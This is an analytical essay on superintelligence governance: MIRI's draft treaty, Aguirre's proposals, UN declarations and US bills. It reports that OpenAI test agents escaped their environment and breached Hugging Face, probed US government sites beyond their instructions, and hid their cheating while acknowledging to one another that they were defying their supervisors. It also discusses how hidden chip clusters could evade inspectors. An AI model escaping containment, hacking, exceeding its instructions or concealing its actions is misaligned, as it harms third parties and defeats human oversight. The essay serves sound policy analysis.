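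A university data center with 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, would have more than 60 times the permitted unregistered capacity. The government would therefore have to declare the data center and admit inspectors, who could install cameras, measure its electricity use, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the university had described them truthfully. The university could still use existing models, but it would have to switch off the chips if the inspectors could not tell what they were doing.

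The reason for watching a site of this size is how quickly it could break the rules. On the assumptions in the treaty's commentary, which are optimistic for the developer, each H100 performs about 9.89 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A thousand of them perform 9.89 × 10^17, and the time to reach the ceiling is:

10^24 ÷ (9.89 × 10^17) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or about 12 days

The university would need the inspectors' consent for any training run longer than 2.8 hours at full speed. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

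The treaty would place new chips under supervision at the factory. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. Members could buy chips from each other with a presumption of approval, while other countries would normally get no chips, which would give governments that wanted AI chips a reason to join.

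### Limits on research

A cap on computation would not work for long if programmers kept finding ways to train more capable models with less of it. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. The ban would also cover funding, publishing and teaching forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

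American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff in total, and a few hundred people are probably critical. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that tens of millions may know the basics.

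### What would happen to violators

Under the treaty, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. If the council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. People who reported violations could claim asylum abroad.

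Penalties would begin with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips, and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take what the treaty calls protective actions, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers, even against countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its larger clusters before leaving.

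The treaty's enforcement system is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Because the council acts by consensus, either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect each to rely on its own intelligence services instead, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. But if US intelligence found a secret Chinese project, the president would have to choose between accepting it and attacking a nuclear power, a much harder target than Iran was. The plan depends on both governments fearing superintelligence enough to obey without being forced, as Scher and colleagues largely accept.

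### Aguirre's alternative

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, had proposed a less intrusive plan in *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. He would also cap the computation used for training, but at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. A second cap would limit running a model to 10^20 operations a second. The university's 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach his training cap. Even 100,000 H100s would need almost four months, so inspectors could concentrate on enormous sites, which are hard to hide.

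For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies more on the courts. Usually a person who sues over a product or service has to show that it was defective or that somebody was negligent. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, so a victim would only have to prove that the system caused the harm. Developers of systems that lack at least one of these properties would face lighter rules. A developer deciding between a narrow tool for designing drugs and a general agent that could do the same job would then have a financial reason to choose the tool.

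Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for, but it cannot compensate anyone for extinction, and a company that expects superintelligence to make it the richest in history may accept the risk of lawsuits. Aguirre's plan depends on its caps in those cases, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves far less room for error than MIRI's. His cap is acceptable to someone who thinks superintelligence needs vastly more computation than today's models, but anyone who thinks a better algorithm might be enough has reason to prefer MIRI's stricter treaty, despite its drawbacks.

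### Whether inspectors could find the chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small clusters would be hard to find. Their estimates of how hard each would be to find can be compared with the time it would need to exceed the treaty's ceiling, calculated in the same way as for the university.

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find, according to the treaty's authors |
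|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

A group with 100 undeclared chips, worth about $3 million, could complete a forbidden training run in four months. The chips would fit in 13 ordinary servers, which satellites would not detect, so investigators would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from insiders. These methods work better for chips that manufacturers have yet to sell than for the large number already in private hands. China's growing chip industry also gives inspectors more factories to watch.

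Chips that report their own use would make the task easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable government. Until then, Scher and colleagues see no alternative to inspectors at the sites except destroying the chips.

Missing a small cluster would not be a disaster in itself. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, so a violator using 2025 methods would have a model weaker than ones already in public use. Tracking can probably stop a secret project as large as the leading companies' data centers. Whether it is good enough overall depends on how much a small cluster could achieve as methods improve.

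### Whether better algorithms would defeat a fixed limit

More efficient training methods would weaken the treaty's compute limit, as they weaken Europe's. Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP after five years would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP (10^24 × 3^5) at the start, which is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok-3. The hidden cluster of 100 chips could then train, in four months, a model that would have needed one of the world's largest data centers when the treaty began.

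A fixed limit therefore fails within a few years unless governments lower it or stop the research. Lowering it repeatedly would eventually require inspecting home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is practical and consider morally undesirable. This is their main reason for proposing restrictions on research, which they call controversial and "normally a bad idea".

The restriction would slow progress, since most researchers obey the law and want to publish and be paid, but it would not necessarily prevent every breakthrough. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer saved about as much computation as two years of average progress. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

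Events since November 2025 have weakened the plan in another way. The treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research by much. If METR is roughly right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, people could use a data center that trains nothing to help invent the next training method. Inspectors would then have to examine what users ask the models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that supervising the use of models would be more invasive than supervising their training, and might become impossible if governments waited too long. Their draft would need much tighter rules on use if countries signed it today.

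### Whether a ban needs too much state power

Under the treaty, governments would keep lists of researchers and question them, decide which ideas professors may teach, and have the means to shut down private computers. The United States and China could also amend the treaty for every other member, because amendments need only the council's consent. A dictator could use many of these powers against people who have nothing to do with superintelligence.

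Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power even more. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting, and shared control among several countries.

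The precedents cited for restricting AI research are less reassuring than they seem. Since 1946 American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether that rule is compatible with freedom of speech. Research on AI algorithms involves far more people than bomb design did, and far more of it has ordinary commercial uses.

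The comparison with a race also assumes that superintelligence is possible and fairly near. People who share that view can reasonably accept inspectors in data centers to avoid something worse, but those who expect superintelligence in a century, or never, would be accepting decades of surveillance to prevent a danger that might not exist. MIRI's plan makes the problem worse because its halt could last decades and would end only when the council agreed to lift it. The restrictions on research are the hardest part to defend to skeptics. Registering large clusters intrudes much less on private life, and governments could start with that while they argue about the rest.

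## Security incidents and the United Nations, summer and autumn 2026

In November 2025, the superintelligence treaty's drafters admitted that governments lacked the political will to sign it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Leaders could now cite an actual case of loss of control, which they had previously known only as a forecast. They discussed it that autumn at the UN General Assembly and at a special summit in Barbados, but issued only non-binding texts.

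### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the wider internet. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that an agent running on the models escaped, got online and attacked Hugging Face.

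According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the models breached Hugging Face while looking for the solution to the test problem. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it. OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

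In effect, the models were cheating on a test. Bostrom's institute had urged the White House in 2016 to support research on such shortcuts. The models did something their developers had not intended, which required neither a goal of their own nor anything close to superintelligence.

The intrusion is better evidence about the dangers of developing AI models than about the dangers of products on sale. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that models are most capable of such operations when the safeguards that normally restrict them have been removed. An ordinary customer would not have had access to such a model. But a company has to remove those safeguards to test how well a model can hack, and it would probably test a far more capable system in the same way.

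OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that defenders need more AI. OpenAI argued that models with strong hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. He wanted every defender to have broad access to AI.

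### Astra and the training pauses

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's version of the safety frameworks that developers promised at Seoul. OpenAI says a model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The company added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

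The framework required OpenAI to slow its work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both events and rapid progress in the company's own research as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. It acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had halted part of its training.

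By early September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. Kovacs (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that the label applies to a model that can independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, across many well-defended systems. OpenAI still planned a broad release, but Fried (2026) reported on September 1 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking functions.

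OpenAI added protections because it was uncertain, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But only 25 days after its "cannot rule out" statement, OpenAI announced a broad release of a model at the most dangerous level it had defined.

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) describes two of them in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one, agents found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In the other, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. The research group Transluce said that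 agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. The following Monday it delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior.

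These later cases did little harm, and the pause came too late to have influenced what leaders signed at the UN earlier that week. The delay in disclosure is more troubling, because the agents had misbehaved over the summer but the public learned of it only after the leaders' main meetings on AI were over.

### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

When OpenAI disclosed the first intrusion, the UN already had two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had created both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces them to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by António Guterres's advisers.

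The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. Each year they summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and they can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution calls for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, much like those of the UN's climate panel. It also limits the panel to civilian AI, so a military project to build superintelligence would fall outside its mandate. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

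The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, scientists and campaigners discuss AI. It has no power to make rules. The first one took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

Loss of control was one concern among many in Geneva. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), the panel warned in the preliminary report it released there about users' mental health, destructive uses, harm to societies, economies and the environment, and the difficulty of controlling the technology. Guterres announced initiatives on child safety, on AI's environmental effects, and on expertise and funding for poorer countries. None dealt specifically with systems that escape their developers.

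Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. On September 21 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). This was a much sharper judgment than its July one, but the panel's mandate still left the response to governments.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland led a group of governments that responded the same day with a one-page declaration, posted by Finland's president. It gives two reasons for acting immediately. The first is that AI systems had recently evaded the safeguards around tests, exploited security flaws and broken into live systems. The second is that prominent researchers and company heads were warning that AI could advance faster than people learn to manage its risks. The declaration names no company, but the first reason closely matches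 what had happened at Hugging Face.

The incidents made the demands more urgent, but most of the ideas predated them. On July 6, before OpenAI's disclosure, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a report in Geneva that proposed testing for safety before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. It also suggested 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP of training compute as an international reference point for extra precautions, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026).

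The leaders made three demands. The first was that developers adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can make testing mandatory, however, and the signatories did not promise to legislate. A rule that takes effect at release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's models broke in during a test, before the more capable of them had reached any customer. Outside evaluators might have found the weakness in the test environment if OpenAI had let them examine it.

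The signatories' second demand is for governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The events of that week support sharing reports. If OpenAI had been required to promptly report how its agents behaved on government websites, the signatories could have taken that behavior into account.

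The third demand is the most ambitious and the most tentative. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" with three functions:

- setting standards
- enabling verification, so that governments can check whether others are keeping to them
- convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold

In August, OpenAI applied its own definition of Critical to its model Astra and chose how to respond. Under the leaders' proposal, the institution could have set a common definition, and somebody other than OpenAI could have checked whether Astra met it. Governments would then have met to discuss what to do.

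The leaders did not say what the governments could decide at such a meeting. They proposed no power to stop training or block a release, set no thresholds, and did not say whether inspectors could enter a company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can enter nuclear sites. Governments would also need to act quickly, because if Astra is typical, they would have less than four weeks between the first warning and the company's decision to release.

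The leaders never used the word superintelligence. An institution that convened states at agreed thresholds could in principle include a threshold for superintelligence, but governments would first have to agree how to recognize it.

### Who signed, and who did not

The original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Most of the others are heads of state or government, including Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, William Ruto of Kenya and Lawrence Wong of Singapore. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

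Press counts vary because the declaration stayed open to new signatures and some reports counted names as countries. A day after publication, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, while Aguirre wrote of 22. By November 20, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

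The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the list that Stanciuc examined. The first two matter most, because the leading AI developers are nearly all American or Chinese. The signatories cannot inspect those companies' laboratories without permission from Washington or Beijing, but they have some influence as buyers and suppliers. The European Union, for instance, can fine developers that sell there, and the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is based in the Netherlands.

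### The General Assembly and the Security Council

Guterres had already told reporters on September 16 that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". He was responding to a proposal from Dario Amodei of Anthropic for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also said that development needed to slow, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the idea and said each developer had to make its own technology safe. Guterres wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. When asked why leaders should not hold an AI summit the following week, he said there was no time to prepare one properly.

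Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI on September 22, in his last address to the assembled leaders. The same day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He had already called the threat that it might destroy humanity "a HOAX". After meeting President Xi Jinping that week, Trump agreed to share information on AI dangers with China, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. His position greatly limits what the UN can do, since the United States can veto any Security Council resolution and refuse to join any new institution.

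The Security Council met on AI the next day, September 23. Altman, Amodei and Delangue briefed its members. They included the head of the company whose models carried out the July intrusion and the head of the company those models attacked. According to Aguirre, the three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Those requests were milder than what Altman and Amodei were saying elsewhere that month. Common tests and disclosure would tell governments more about frontier models without slowing any company down. Any company could accept them without fear that a rival would gain much from refusing, which is not true of a pause. The requests overlap with the first two demands in the leaders' declaration, so by late September two of the leading developers and more than 20 governments wanted broadly similar testing and reporting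 rules, though they had not agreed on who would enforce them.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, later said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. If each leader represented a different UN member, that is about 70% of the 193 members.

The figure shows that AI has become an ordinary subject for heads of government, including many whose countries have no AI industry. It is much weaker evidence of concern about superintelligence. Gill did not explain how the UN counted, and a leader worried about jobs, deepfakes or missing out on AI's benefits could have raised a concern about AI without considering loss of control. With only two years to compare, nobody can tell how much of the rise followed the release of ChatGPT and how much followed the summer's incidents. Concern also did not lead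 most countries to sign anything. The 32 states behind the September declaration are less than a quarter of 135.

### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres's summit took place two months later, on November 23, in Bridgetown. He hosted it with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. The organizers expected about 150 participants in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the scientific panel. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the organizers also expected Chinese experts. The hosts left military uses off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text.

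Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also wants it to support countries that cannot put these into practice alone (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He urged governments to develop the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

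A year is very fast by UN standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost nine years from first resolution to signature. The deadline is conceivable only because Guterres asked for much less than a treaty. Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build national systems, not as a treaty or regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the date.

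### Capacity and a voice for small states

Much of the discussion in Bridgetown was about countries that will use frontier models without building any. Gill said that many of them cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for a cyberattack. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to cyberattacks and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have no team to call if an agent like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a hospital.

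A test in English, however strict, could also miss failures in other languages. In a brief published the day before the summit, the scientific panel argued that countries should test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have some computing power. The summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Regional pools would suit some plans for controlling superintelligence, because a few large sites are easier to inspect than many small ones. Giving every country computing power fits less well with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, under which countries that stayed outside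 the agreement would normally get no AI chips.

Mottley wanted a say in the rules as well. She said small states often have no chance to share their views on rules that affect them. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government needed a "kill switch" to use on the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both. She wanted the power to stop using a model to be "a condition of the sale".

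Such a switch would protect Barbados from a product it had bought and no longer trusted, but not from an agent attacking from a data center abroad, which is how the bank in the question would probably be hacked. Her answer on payment fits that case better, because a company that has to compensate its victims has a reason to contain its agents wherever they run. But Barbados would need a court able to enforce a judgment against a foreign company.

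Delangue's remedy of open models would give small states tools they could run and test on their own computers and switch off without asking anyone. But it also has a drawback for them, because once a model is public, nobody can recall the copies that other people hold, including attackers.

### Whether calls are enough

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the September speeches but said they were not enough. Its president, Aguirre, wrote in a September 24 statement that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". He asked every country to adopt four measures immediately rather than wait for an international body.

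| | Leaders' declaration, September 21 | Aguirre, September 24 | Guterres, November 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and licenses | Mandatory tests before release, with independent evaluation | Licenses before development and before release | Common approaches to testing, with independent evaluation |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | No specific demand | Openness about serious incidents and near misses |
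| Liability | None | Companies liable; executives criminally liable for significant harm | None |
| Halt to development | None | Yes, for the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement | None |
| Companies that do not comply | No penalty | Exclusion from the market | No penalty |
| International body | Explore creating one | No specific demand | Independent oversight, form undecided |

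Aguirre's first measure fits the Hugging Face case better than the leaders' does, because it would require a license before development, while a model was still in the laboratory. But most governments would be unable to carry it out. A country with no team to respond to a cyberattack has nobody to judge whether a frontier model is controllable, so its license would give little assurance.

The leaders' best defense is that a mild text can bring in governments that would refuse a strict one. Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and Germany have very different interests in AI, and all four signed. Demanding a halt to recursive self-improvement would probably have shortened the list of signatories, which would still have lacked the two countries where most of the work takes place. Aguirre can answer that the signatures have not yet obliged any company to do anything.

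The easiest measure for countries without an AI industry to use would be excluding companies from their markets. In a video message to Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of what he called the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Mottley's condition of sale rests on the same idea. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company would lose little revenue by leaving, but losing the European Union and the other signatories of the September declaration together would cost it a lot. But the threat works only on developers that want to sell their models. A company that used a superintelligence privately, to trade shares or design its own products, could do without those markets for some time.

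## The United States in 2026: a bill to ban superintelligence, a president opposed, and state laws

The leaders who met at the UN could only ask American AI companies to accept limits. Congress had the power to impose them, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a law against superintelligence. President Trump opposed federal restrictions and relied on promises from the companies, so the states made the main American rules for frontier models that courts can enforce.

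### A forerunner: the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, about three weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. They wanted to test powerful models for dangerous behavior rather than ban them, and their bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a testing program. Companies that did not comply would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

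Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. It defines superintelligence as AI that can operate on its own for long periods and has superhuman cognitive abilities, according to a summary by CongressDocket. Officials would have to study whether AI could reach that level or escape human control. They would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki. The energy secretary would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight.

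The design is cautious because Congress would learn much more about frontier models before deciding whether to forbid any. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

### What Sanders and Casar would ban

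Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and published its text on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

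Under the summary by Sanders and Casar, a system would count as superintelligent if it met either of two definitions. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across many kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. The second is close to the definitions in MIRI's draft treaty and the British bill, and has the same drawback that nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

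The bill would also ban weaker systems that might lead to superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and an article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, these include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
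- deceive people
- modify its own functions

Under the bill, one trait would be enough to make it illegal for anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even for use inside a company. This wording fills a gap in the leaders' declaration of September 21, which would require tests only before deployment.

### The pause, the new department and the penalties

Developers of advanced AI would have to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it to the public. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

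Sanders and Casar set no date for the pause to end. The European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models two years after the act entered into force, and the American department would have to be built from nothing. If a president who disliked regulation left the department unstaffed, the pause would last longer, which would not help the companies.

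The department would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. Its staff would monitor frontier models throughout development and use. They would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying one is realistic only under the bill's lower definition, which covers a model that matches people at most tasks. Officials could order a company to delete such a model, though they would have to find every copy. If a system could already disempower humanity, they would probably be too late.

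People who broke the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar modeled the prison term on existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In American criminal law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an engineer meant to build a banned system.

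The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, coordination with allies, and tools such as export controls. The new department would pursue the ban with the State Department. But American companies would have to stop without waiting for other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

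### Testing the definition on Astra

Critics argue that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. OpenAI's Astra is a good test case because the company has said the model reaches the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

| What the bill covers | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|
| Matches people across many kinds of task | Probably, if the comparison is with an average adult; unclear if it is with the best expert in each field |
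| Could easily be modified to do so | Probably; a developer can add tools or remove safeguards without training a new model |
| Could disempower humanity | No public evidence that it could |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably; the sponsors say today's models can automate such research |
| Hacks into computers | Yes, by OpenAI's own assessment |
| Deceives people | Probably; other OpenAI models hid their cheating in the Hugging Face case |

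The main definition does not say whose performance the machine has to match, which is what a court would most need to know. A frontier model can often translate a contract, repair a large program and explain a proof in the same afternoon, which most adults cannot do, but few such models could run a small business for a year without help. A prosecutor could argue that the first three tasks are a broad range, and a defense lawyer could respond with the tasks the model does badly.

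That argument would hardly matter for Astra, because its hacking ability would make it illegal under the list of precursors. The critics are therefore right about the bill's reach. The sponsors themselves said in their September announcement, which Schlangen quotes, that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the sponsors' list of banned traits.

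The sponsors justify such a broad bill by arguing that current models are already escaping control. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build more advanced products is irresponsible. He and Casar cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would also come too late if the system could resist the people enforcing it. To avoid that problem, a ban has to apply to systems with weaker abilities, including some that would never have become dangerous.

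Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak by itself, since governments already forbid people to keep explosives or dangerous germs before any accident happens. His complaint about unclear wording is stronger. The bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and it describes a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A programmer who has downloaded an open model that is good at finding security flaws "possesses" it, and might not know whether keeping it is a crime.

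Removing the banned abilities may also be harder than the sponsors suggest. A model finds a flaw in a program in much the same way whether its user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded from the July break-in that defenders need more access to such models, but the bill would take the best ones away. The new department could try to license those models for defensive work, but the sponsors' summary describes no such exception.

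### Support for the bill and its prospects

People inside AI companies have mostly supported milder measures. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to make a slowdown possible, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted companies and governments to coordinate one. A company can support either idea and still oppose a law that makes its current models illegal.

Some campaigners who worry about superintelligence also did not endorse the bill. One was Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China on AI. He said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but called for "a more measured approach".

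The bill has almost no chance in its present form. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that members had reached no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

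### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has already begun promoting a smaller bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a day after METR published its estimate that AI had helped Anthropic double its rate of progress. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject "a really important priority" for the new Congress and said he thought some Republicans might support it.

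A narrower bill would avoid the argument over whether a machine matches people at most tasks, and it would target the process that worries forecasters most. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, which does not define the term.

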